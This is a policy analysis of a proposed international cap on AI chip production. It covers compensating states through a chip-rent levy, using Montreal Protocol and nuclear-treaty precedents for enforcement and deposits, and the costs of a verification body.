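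But the lost profit would be much larger than the cost of conversion. China gave up its whole CFC industry for $150 million, and the memory maker SK hynix earned more than 400 times that in operating profit in a single quarter of 2026. Two years' sales would be enormous for any company in the AI chip supply chain, and the company's government would presumably ask for more than the price of new machinery.

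Kelly notes that ozone-depleting chemicals were not central to any country's economy, but India still worried about losing its independence over refrigerants. Governments see AI chips as a source of military and economic power, and China has restricted imports of American chips to avoid relying on them. A state that thinks its security depends on making chips might refuse to stop making them for any sum the fund could pay.

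Every country also had to cut CFCs to zero eventually, so nobody had to negotiate permanent shares. In the running example, a cap would leave 3 million AI chips a year to divide, and each quota would be worth money for as long as the cap lasted.

The one way a chip fund might improve on the Multilateral Fund is in its source of money. Donor governments pay for the Multilateral Fund out of their budgets, so it competes with their other spending. The members never tied it to the windfall from CFCs, although in 1993 alone the American CFC tax raised more than three times what donors had promised India and China for the fund's first three years. A levy on chip rents would not need new pledges every three years, but its revenue would still depend on chip prices and on the producing states that collected it.

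States would also come to the negotiations expecting to be paid. In London, one large donor insisted that the ozone fund should set no precedent, and DeSombre reports that the United States at first opposed the fund because it feared setting one. The fund set a precedent anyway, and the major global environmental treaties that followed all included money for developing countries' incremental costs.

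A trade ban might work better for chips than it did for CFCs. China could ignore the CFC ban for a while because it had twelve factories of its own. No producing state today makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself, so if the others refused to trade with one that left the agreement, they could hurt it far more than the Montreal Protocol's members could have hurt China. China is again the most likely exception, because it has Huawei's accelerators.

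## Should the money go to chip-producing states or to those left out?

The middle estimate is that the levy could repay only about a fifth of what buyers and chip makers would lose under a cap, so negotiators would have to choose whose consent to pay for. Producing states can break the cap by making more chips. Non-producing states would pay the higher price, and some of them could help others get around the limits.

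### The producers' claim

The best argument for paying producing states is that only they can flood the market. In the running example, if one of the three equal producers defects, it adds 2 million chips a year to a world supply of 3 million and shrinks the fund.

There are also very few producing states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of product under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Nearly every producing state therefore hosts a step that the others can't easily replace, and could ask for a large share of the money. If four of them demanded $40 billion each, a fund of $100 billion would be $60 billion short before paying anyone else.

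Hosting one step of chip production gives a state less leverage than it seems to. The Netherlands, for example, makes lithography machines but no AI chips. If it left the agreement and stopped selling the machines, world chip output would fall, which would not breach the cap. It could break the cap only by supplying machines to another state that wanted to overproduce.

Producers may also need no payment, because without a levy they keep the rent. If chip makers competed, governments could take nearly all of it and leave them no worse off than before the cap. Actual chip makers have a lot of market power and would lose profits they already earn, so if they demanded full compensation, they would mostly be asking to keep their monopoly rent.

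Under a levy, paying a producing state amounts to letting it keep some of what its own factories earn. A state that collects $50 billion and is owed $20 billion could send the fund $30 billion, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone to send its share back.

### The claim of the states left out

Non-producing states would pay more for chips because of a danger that other countries' companies created. India and China made a similar argument about CFCs, and it is already part of the AI debate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists unequal access to computing power and chip manufacturing among the problems to solve, and calls for international coordination to make access "equitable and controllable". It suggests modelling negotiations on the UN climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every state has duties but rich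 states have heavier ones.

Some of these states also have leverage because they host data centres or resell chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes how Chinese AI developers had been renting American computing power in overseas data centres. A US rule closed that loophole in November and added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion was high. The Commerce Department also blacklisted seven companies in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

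The United Arab Emirates is in a similar position on a larger scale. The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* reports that G42, an Abu Dhabi company, planned what was expected to be the largest AI campus outside the United States, and that an American congressman feared China would use it to get American technology. A state like this can't overproduce chips, but it could make a cap very hard to verify. It might eventually build a chip factory, though it would need foreign machines.

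One argument for paying the states left out is that it would probably be cheap. A country that buys few chips loses little from the cap, so a modest sum could persuade it to admit inspectors and register its chips. A treaty that most governments support would also be harder to dismiss as a cartel of rich countries.

One reply is that members could refuse to trade with states that stayed out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a scheme in which certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both adopted it, other states would have a strong incentive to sign. Under Belfield's similar Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Most non-producing states also host few AI chips, so paying all of them to cooperate would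 be wasteful.

However, a trade ban is weaker against a state that already has chips. Once members have cut that state off, it has less to lose by hosting smuggled chips. It seems sensible to pay the main hosts for particular services, such as inspections and chip registers, and to treat any wider payments as a matter of fairness.

### China's terms

China makes fewer and less advanced AI chips than its American, Taiwanese and South Korean competitors, and a cap could keep it in that position. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that China would refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that left it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be prepared to use the threat of "throttling", rather than a payment, to bring China to a mutual deal.

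A year earlier, Goldstein and Salib had taken a softer position in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), where they called international collaboration the rational American response to China's advances.

The obvious way to throttle is to control chips and computing power more tightly. Rhodium Group estimated how this would change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms in 2030.

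| | Lenient US controls | Strict US controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| China's chip production grows fast | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The threat is therefore strong only if China's factories fall short. Chinese leaders are betting that they won't, so the threat may not frighten them much. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also show that it will turn away American chips it is allowed to buy. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably not commit fully to strict controls, partly because it fears retaliation.

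A payment could make up for lost sales, but it would not move China out of second place. China might care more about how many chips it gets. Suppose the United States has 6 million AI chips and China has 1 million, the two countries receive 3 million new ones a year between them, and chips never wear out. If they divide the new chips in proportion to their existing stocks, the United States will always have six times as many. If they take 1.5 million each, after four years the United States will have 12 million and China 7 million.

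The equal split gives China about 1.07 million more chips a year than the proportional one. At $50,000 per permit, that concession is worth about $54 billion a year. The fund would not have to pay it, but American buyers would get over 40 percent fewer new chips, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China would be unlikely to agree to that.

Recent history makes China even less likely to agree. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, and describes how China gradually became the main target. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls one strand of that policy "freeze-in-place". Beijing would probably see a chip cap proposed by Washington as another export control.

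In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but China gave up little by agreeing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing is far less likely to accept agreements that constrain its AI development. Hsiao reports that even Amodei, who proposed pacing, concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, sees more hope for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

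The Center for American Progress argues that a pacing deal needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. That seems right, and it means the terms have to leave China better off than it expects to be without a deal. A threat can do that by making the alternative worse, but it doesn't make second place more acceptable to China, so the threat would probably have to be paired with a larger quota.

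### Firms and workers

A cap would also hurt companies and workers inside each country. ASML and other equipment makers sell machines for new production lines, and if chip output halved, their customers would need few new lines for years. Construction firms and electricians would lose work on data centres.

An international fund would struggle to judge thousands of such claims, so governments would have to settle them at home. The Dutch government could count ASML's loss as part of its own claim on the fund, provided the fund did not also pay ASML directly. Cloud companies have a weaker case than the people who build for them, because the rising value of their installed chips would offset some of their losses on new ones.

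The United States has compensated people for losses from policy changes before, with mixed results. When Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it paid quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, financed by a charge on tobacco manufacturers and importers. Hired farm workers got nothing. A federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, created in 1962, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed it. Since such programmes can lapse, workers displaced by a chip cap would have reason to want their money early.

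### Dividing $100 billion

Suppose the fund has $100 billion a year to distribute, slightly more than the middle estimate. It could pay according to loss, power to break the cap, population or need. The table divides the world into five groups. The populations are real but rounded, and the total loss of $460 billion comes from the middle estimate. The other figures, including the split of the loss, are invented and assume an American government far more worried about AI than the present one.

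| | Yearly loss from cap | What added safety is worth to it | Payment it needs | Population | Extra chips it could make outside the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $250 billion | $225 billion | $25 billion | 0.3 billion | 600,000 |
| Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | $60 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | 0.1 billion | 800,000 |
| China | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | 1.4 billion | 600,000 |
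| Other rich countries | $70 billion | $80 billion | none | 0.9 billion | none |
| Everyone else | $30 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | 5.5 billion | none |

A group supports the agreement if its payment and the value it puts on safety together cover its loss. The need rule in the next table gives all the money to the last group.

| | By loss | By power to break the cap | By population | By need |
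|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $54 billion | $30 billion | $4 billion, **opposes** | $0, **opposes** |
| Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | $13 billion, **opposes** | $40 billion | $1 billion, **opposes** | $0, **opposes** |
| China | $11 billion, **opposes** | $30 billion | $17 billion, **opposes** | $0, **opposes** |
| Other rich countries | $15 billion | $0 | $11 billion | $0 |
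| Everyone else | $7 billion | $0, **opposes** | $67 billion | $100 billion |

Paying states according to their losses, though seemingly fair, gives the United States more than twice what it needs and leaves China and the three supplier states opposed. It also gives $15 billion to other rich countries, which would have supported the cap without payment. Paying by population or need makes every producer oppose the cap, which could not last against their opposition.

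Paying by power wins the support of all the producers, but it gives the non-producing states $5 billion less than they would need to support the agreement, a gap of less than a dollar a person. The fund could close this gap by also counting the chips that a state could help to hide. If the non-producing states could hide 120,000 smuggled chips a year, they would get about $6 billion. The United States and China would get $28 billion each, the supplier states would get $38 billion, and every group would support the agreement.

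This rule rewards states for becoming dangerous to the agreement. If a government expected the rule, it would build chip factories before the talks, much as China went on building halon plants while it applied for money to convert one. Negotiators could limit this by measuring capacity as of a date before they announced the rule.

The fund could instead pay each group exactly what it needs. That would cost $85 billion and leave $15 billion for other purposes. But each government would have reason to understate what safety is worth to it.

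China's position could make all of these arrangements unworkable. If its leaders would give up another $40 billion a year to avoid being held in second place, China needs $65 billion instead of $25 billion. The groups then need $125 billion in total, so no division of $100 billion will satisfy everyone.

### Cash or computing power

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power; access to finished AI systems; and money. They point out that money is the most flexible because a government can spend it on chips or anything else. Recipients may therefore value it more than goods of equal cost.

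A cap strengthens this argument, because chips would have a high resale price. Suppose the fund let poorer countries buy 150,000 chips at the production cost of $20,000 each. It would give up $7.5 billion in levies. The countries could resell the chips for $70,000 each, so they would benefit about as much as they would from $7.5 billion in cash. But the verification body would then have to trace the chips.

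Chips are also of little use without engineers, data and a reliable electricity supply, which many poor countries lack. Access to finished AI systems requires less from the recipient but still costs money. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A cap would tend to make such services more expensive, because the companies running them would pay more for chips.

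Access still has some advantages over cash. If chip makers ration their output among favoured customers, cash may not buy any chips, so a guaranteed allocation would be valuable. Governments that want their own AI industry may prefer access for the same reason. Donors may find access easier to defend at home. American officials have supported spreading American AI abroad to counter China's influence, and subsidised access would create customers for American companies.

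The fund could also keep the chips in a monitored data centre and let recipients use them remotely. That would reduce the risk of misuse, but recipients would depend on whoever controlled the site. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country can end up more vulnerable if it plans around a benefit and the provider then withdraws it. They also cite models in which sharing technology makes a race worse, because a lagging state that would have stayed out now thinks it can win. Under a cap, giving a chip to one recipient means someone else does not get it, so the danger depends mainly on which countries get the chips.

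Cash is probably better than chips for a poor country with few data centres. A country such as India, which has many engineers and wants its own AI industry, might reasonably prefer chips.

### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known example of trading access to technology for restraint. Most members gave up the right to nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

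Proposals for AI borrow from this bargain. In Belfield's plan, access to advanced chips is the main incentive for states to take part, and an international agency both monitors them and promotes access to AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest an American offer modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries.

Developing countries have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test in 1974 and restricted sales of sensitive equipment, even to treaty members. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from one of its main rules, giving it access to trade that members had accepted inspections to get. The International Atomic Energy Agency pays for inspections mostly from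 compulsory contributions but relies heavily on voluntary ones for technical aid, so inspections have more secure funding than the aid members were promised in return.

Exporters had reason to be cautious. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced security threats. Chips raise the same problem, since a data centre built for hospitals can also be used to train a dangerous model.

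About 190 states belong to the treaty despite these complaints, so a vague promise of technology did not keep many away. But most members had no plans for a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India objected above all to a permanent division between states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. China was among the states favoured by that division, but a chip cap based on current production would put it among the disadvantaged ones.

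A chip agreement could avoid some of the complaints by stating how much each country will receive and when, and by paying for benefits and inspections from the same compulsory levy.

### A rival offer from Beijing

Developing countries may soon be able to compare a fund's offer with one from China. On 13 September 2026 Xi Jinping told a BRICS summit in New Delhi that China would lead in creating an open-source AI zone for the group's 11 members, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). Caixin's *习近平就推进“大金砖合作”提出人工智能开源普惠等五项倡议* (2026) adds that China would support joint work on large language models and run training courses. Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026) reports that Xi also offered a shared cloud platform and help with automated factories, and called for developing countries to have a stronger voice in international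 institutions.

Open-source models solve part of the trust problem because nobody can take back a model once a country has downloaded it, whereas an American company can cut off access to a model it hosts. But China could still stop releasing new versions. The title of *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) indicates that Beijing was considering curbs on its own models when Xi made the offer.

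A free model also needs chips to run on. In the running example, a thousand chips cost $20 million without a cap and $70 million with one, so the cap would make China's offer less useful unless China supplied cheap chips too. If China stayed outside the agreement, it could sell Huawei's chips for less than the price under the cap to countries that already used Chinese models. If China joined, the fund and the open-source zone could complement each other, since countries could spend their payments on chips to run Chinese models.

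India might bargain with both sides. *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes how India used its AI summit in Delhi to propose a path between Washington and Beijing. The United Arab Emirates belongs to BRICS and hosts American computing power. Competition between Washington and Beijing for such countries raises the payment needed to win their consent. In the worked allocation, the poorer countries need $5 billion a year to support the cap. If China offered them benefits worth $10 billion a year for staying out, they would need $15 billion.

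The extra money might not go to the poorest countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread around the world. A country that neither of them courts would do better under a fixed rule, such as payment by population, than in a bidding war.

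## Does withholding money make states comply?

A state that has joined the cap could collect money from the fund while secretly making extra chips. The fund can threaten to stop paying any state that does this, but the threat works only if the payments the state expects to lose are worth more than its gain from cheating.

### When the threat works

Suppose a state receives $2 billion a year for as long as it obeys. Money that comes later is worth less to it, and at a discount rate of 10 percent all the future payments together are worth 2/0.10, or $20 billion today. Call that value V. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch the state, s the chance that the fund then really stops paying, and G the gain from cheating. The threat works if

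d × s × V > G.

If inspectors catch cheating half the time and the fund always stops paying when they do, a state that cheats can expect to lose $10 billion. Hiding 100,000 chips for one year, at a rent of $50,000 each, would bring in $5 billion, so the state is better off complying. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| | Gain from cheating | Expected loss | Does the threat work? |
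|---|---|---|---|
| One year of cheating | $5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Two years, with one inspection at the end | $9.5 billion | $9.1 billion | No, narrowly |
| Three years, with one inspection at the end | $13.7 billion | $8.3 billion | No |
| One year, and the chips bring a military advantage worth $8 billion | $13 billion | $10 billion | No |
| One year, and leaders discount the future at 30% | $5 billion | $3.3 billion | No |
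| One year, and the fund stops paying only two in five of the states it catches | $5 billion | $4 billion | No |

With a single inspection at the end, each extra year of cheating increases the gain and delays the loss. With yearly inspections, though, a state would do better by complying. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it each year, a state that cheated until it was caught would get about $11 billion on average, including the payments it received before then, compared with $20 billion if it complied.

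Military advantage is harder to offset. A government that valued it at more than $15 billion would cheat even if it were certain to lose every future payment.

These figures also assume that the hidden factory closes once inspectors find it. If it stayed open, the state would lose $2 billion a year but keep earning $5 billion, so withholding alone would never deter the state. Members would also have to cut off the factory's supply of machines, memory or designs.

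### How the ozone treaty handles a breach

In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members set up an Implementation Committee of five governments, later ten, to deal with breaches. A member can report another member or itself, and the treaty's secretariat can raise a case. The committee questions the government concerned, publishes a report and makes recommendations to the full meeting of members. The meeting then decides whether to offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

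*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) examines the committee's first five years, when it dealt mostly with missing data. In 1993 the committee summoned nine governments that had not reported their baseline figures, the starting point for measuring later cuts. Six came, and five countries handed over the data at the meeting or shortly before it, so embarrassment was enough when compliance was easy.

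In 1994, the treaty's members added a threat to cut off funding to any developing country that had received money to collect its baseline data but still failed to report it. When the committee recommended removing Mauritania's right to funding, the country submitted its data within days. This is the clearest success for withholding money in the treaty's early record, but Mauritania only had to report data.

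The 1994 rule did not cover the yearly reports that show whether a country is keeping to its limits. In 1995 about half the members had not yet reported for 1993. The *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that 12 countries with no data for 2025 had still asked the fund for money. Five others had exceeded their limits on HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs in many uses. The Central African Republic was 54 percent over, but it could not lose payments under an HCFC phase-out plan because it had no approved plan.

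### Paying in instalments

The Multilateral Fund pays for its larger agreements in instalments. In 2013 it promised China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030 and close idle factories, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). The fund would verify China's cuts before releasing each further payment.

Phase-out agreements usually also contain a penalty clause, which deducts a set amount for each kilogram above the limit, up to the size of the instalment the country is requesting. If the instalment is $10 million and the deduction is $100 a kilogram, a country that exceeds its limit by 20 tonnes loses $2 million, and one that exceeds it by 100 tonnes loses the whole instalment. A small deduction is easier to impose than a complete cut-off, so the threat is more believable. But any excess beyond 100 tonnes brings no further deduction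 from that instalment.

Instalments also give the fund less leverage as it pays them out. After nine of ten equal payments, only a tenth of the money is left to withhold. This matters less for a dismantled factory than for a chip cap, which states could break in any year. To keep its leverage, the fund would have to continue paying for as long as the cap lasted.

### Russia and its neighbours

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned that they would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use and wanted five more years. The committee treated their statement as a report against themselves and split it into separate cases. Poland and Bulgaria had some chance of complying in 1996, but the other three needed expensive projects, which the Multilateral Fund could not pay for because none of the three countries counted as developing.

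The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, would pay only if the committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The committee found all three first drafts inadequate. Russia, which had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, even for estimates, now delivered all of it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* also required Russia to report every year and made payment depend on Russia settling any problems with the committee.

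Russia was in breach in 1996, as it had predicted. Its use of the main CFCs nevertheless fell by 41 percent that year, from 20,990 to 12,345 tonnes (weighted by ozone damage), according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. Aid probably contributed little to that fall, because the GEF was still waiting for the committee's advice late in 1995. Russian industry was shrinking anyway, and CFC production was already far below the 28,000 tonnes that Russia's own plan allowed.

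By 1998 Russia expected to remain in breach until at least 2000. The members decided to keep supporting it and treating it like a member in good standing as long as it met new targets. If it failed to end production by June 2000, they would consider trade measures to cut off the supply of CFCs. Meanwhile, a World Bank initiative raised money to compensate the factories' owners. *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*, published by edie, quotes the head of UNEP as saying the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. Russia stopped production in December 2000, about six months late, and the members did not impose the trade measures.

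The aid seems to have worked mainly as an offer. Russia produced data and a serious plan to get it, and the owners gave up their factories in return for compensation. Russia did not lose the aid over its years in breach, which was probably sensible because the aid was paying for the closures.

### The illegal CFC-11

China's case tested the fund against hidden production, a problem closer to the one a chip cap would face. In May 2018 a paper in *Nature* reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half since 2013. Emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists later traced more than half of the rise to eastern China, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024).

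The Environmental Investigation Agency bought and tested chemicals in China and found that makers of insulating foam were using CFC-11. It estimated that this caused emissions of 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year. It said the makers used CFC-11 because stricter building standards and the phase-out of an HCFC had made the legal alternative more expensive. If so, the treaty's later cuts to HCFCs had made it profitable to violate its earlier ban on CFCs.

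China at first denounced the Environmental Investigation Agency's report as baseless. Within months, it had inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and uncovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the estimated emissions. In *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, the agency noted that more than 85 percent of the companies it surveyed had confirmed using the chemical, and that China's enforcement data did not explain the scale of the problem. China also ran a second national campaign, offered rewards to informants and later raised its penalties, and emissions fell sharply.

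Japan warned early on that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFCs. Other members were unwilling to punish anyone until somebody had independently verified the findings, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*. In 2019 the fund's Executive Committee welcomed China's measures, suggested an outside study of what had gone wrong, and noted that China would report back at two later meetings, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*. Yang concludes that China avoided both formal blame and any penalty. Despite Japan's warning, the fund's three-year budget grew from $540 million when the scandal broke to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, largely because of new work on HFCs.

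Paying in instalments did not prevent the cheating. The fund paid China to close its registered CFC factories, and China had closed them by 2010. The illegal plants were small and hidden, and they supplied more foam makers than regulators could watch closely. By then the only money left to withhold was for other chemicals, including payments under the HCFC agreement that averaged a little over $20 million a year. That money went to the government and to HCFC producers, not to the plants making CFC-11.

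The threat may still have given the Chinese government a reason to act. At the American price of 1990, 11,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would have sold for only about $17 million a year, and the profit went to obscure companies that the government had no reason to protect. China was also worried about its reputation, so the effect of the money is impossible to isolate. Hidden AI chips would be different because the government itself might want them.

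### A gap with no culprit

The treaty now faces a similar problem with HFC-23, one of the most powerful greenhouse gases, which is a by-product of making HCFC-22. If China and India had cut their emissions as they reported, world emissions should have fallen by almost 90 percent between 2015 and 2017. Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that world emissions had instead reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Earlier, under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits for burning HFC-23, and some deliberately made more of it to burn.

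The gap remained when the treaty's members met in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations, or on proposals to improve licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade.

Members have been discussing such improvements since 2020. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) points out that a member only has to report that it has set up a licensing system for imports and exports, and nobody checks whether the system meets the treaty's requirements. A secretariat review of 100 such systems found that only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports.

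Before a fund can withhold money over a gap in the world total, it has to know which state is responsible and persuade the other members. China is the state most often suspected in the case of HFC-23, but when the United States proposed a decision on the gas in 2024, China proposed its own draft and the members settled on a compromise. So d in the formula is the chance of proving which state cheated, which can be much lower than the chance of noticing that some state did.

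### Why donors keep paying

Development aid provides more evidence on s, the chance that a donor carries out its threat. From the 1980s the World Bank lent to governments on condition that they reformed their economies. The economist Jakob Svensson found in 2003 that the share of a loan the Bank paid out had little relation to how far the government had reformed. Paul Collier gives the example of Kenya, which received Bank money for the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and reversed the reform each time.

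Aid agencies have budgets to spend, and their staff get little credit for withholding money. Victor observed that the Multilateral Fund's agencies were likewise concerned mainly with paying out money and often took the recipient's side. Christopher Kilby found in 2009 that the World Bank enforced its conditions less strictly on countries friendly with the United States. A chip fund would face similar pressure if the state breaking the treaty were an ally of a large member.

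Donors may also have good reasons to forgive a breach. Stopping the money can hurt people who had no part in it, or end the project that would have fixed it. Victor thought the ozone fund should use the threat of withholding money sparingly, because a group of countries that lost funding might leave the treaty and produce ozone-depleting chemicals outside it. A chip fund would face the same risk with any state that could build or hide a chip factory.

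Svensson's remedy was to promise a fixed sum to a group of countries and divide it by performance. Money withheld from one country would go to the others. A chip fund could easily adopt this rule, since the rent already fixes the fund's size. In the running case, if ten states each receive $2 billion and one loses its share, the other nine get about $220 million more each. They would then have a reason to insist on penalizing a state that cheated, but also to accuse an innocent one.

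### States that pay in

Withholding money gives no leverage over a state that pays more into the fund than it takes out. In its first five years, the committee discussed every major obligation under the ozone treaty except the duty to contribute to the Multilateral Fund, although Italy persistently failed to pay. The United States had initially proposed an elaborate procedure for handling breaches. Victor writes that it lost enthusiasm from 1990 because a strong committee might find it in breach over its own contributions.

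The problem would be worse with a chip levy, because the producing states would hold the money first. A producing state might owe the fund $30 billion after keeping its own share. If it broke the cap, the fund would have no payment to withhold, and the state could also keep the $30 billion.

### Deposits

Economists have proposed collecting money from states before they can cheat. Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt published a scheme in 2009 in which every member pays a deposit on joining and gets it back only if it meets its obligations. Jon Hovi and colleagues adapted the idea to climate treaties in 2012. Each government would pay a deposit when it ratified, add to it every year until its emissions limit took effect, and get everything back with interest if it met the limit.

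Deposits are better at making members comply than at making states join, as the earlier example of five identical states shows. Each gets 6 if all five act, but one that stops acting gets 8. If each has paid a deposit of 3, a state that stops loses it and is left with 5, so it carries on. Under Gerber and Wichardt's rules, the agreement starts only if all five pay, and otherwise those who paid get their money back. A state that refuses to pay therefore gets nothing instead of 6. But the other four would gain 4 each by going ahead without it, so it might refuse in the hope that they will.

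The state that could hide 100,000 chips for a year, with an even chance of discovery, would need more than $10 billion on deposit. The fund could build up that deposit by holding back the state's first five annual payments. If the state had to borrow the money at 8 percent while the deposit earned 4 percent, the deposit would cost it $400 million a year. A large producer would need a far bigger deposit, because in the running example a producer that openly left the treaty would gain $40 billion in the first year, and more each year until the other members stopped it.

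An institution outside the state's control has to hold the money. The United States would not leave $40 billion in a Chinese bank, and China has reason to distrust Western banks because Western governments have kept about $300 billion of Russia's reserves frozen since 2022. A neutral central bank, or the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, might be acceptable to both countries.

The end of the Iran hostage crisis provides a precedent. In 1981 the United States and Iran agreed to place $1 billion of Iran's frozen money with a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. A tribunal in The Hague could order payments from the account to Americans with claims against Iran, who eventually received more than $2 billion. Iran had promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been failing to do so since 1992. It was much easier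 for the tribunal to pay claims from money already in the account than to make Iran add more.

Letting other governments decide whether to withhold money would be risky. The European Union's budget rules let it demand an interest-free deposit from a euro member that persistently borrowed too much, and turn the deposit into a fine. When France and Germany broke the borrowing limit in 2003, finance ministers suspended the procedure before either country had to make a deposit.

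The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has no deposits, but it would create a council of 15 states that could order surprise inspections by a simple majority. The same council could rule on deposits, though the United States and China would probably refuse to stake tens of billions of dollars on a majority vote. Independent arbitrators who could instruct the bank directly would be more acceptable. They would need a deadline, because otherwise a state could dispute the evidence for a year and keep making chips.

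## Could a chip levy pay for the verification body?

Threatening to withhold money deters a state only if it expects inspectors to catch it cheating. The inspectors therefore need reliable funding every year, even when a large member dislikes their findings. Existing inspectorates rely mainly on government contributions, and in 2026 two of the most important nearly ran out of cash.

### What the inspectors would do

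*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored data centres, checking what those data centres do, and finding undeclared chips. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements it compares, seven call for on-site inspectors and six for tracking chip production, but only three for inspecting chip factories.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few plants make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

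Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the sites it located held only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones.

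Monitoring what chips do would probably take the most people, because people would have to do the work until hardware mechanisms are ready. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs, such as a meter inside the chip that counts its operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

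A cap on production alone would need a much smaller body. Its inspectors would count chips leaving the factories and look for undeclared plants, but they wouldn't need to know how the chips were used.

### What it might cost

Three existing bodies give a sense of scale: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty to enter into force (CTBTO). Staff numbers are approximate.

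| | Yearly budget | Staff | Verification work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €436 million, of which about €160 million for nuclear verification | 2,500 | Almost 3,000 field inspections a year |
| OPCW | €83 million, of which €33 million for verification | 500 | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 |
| CTBTO | About $130 million | 300 | About 300 monitoring stations |

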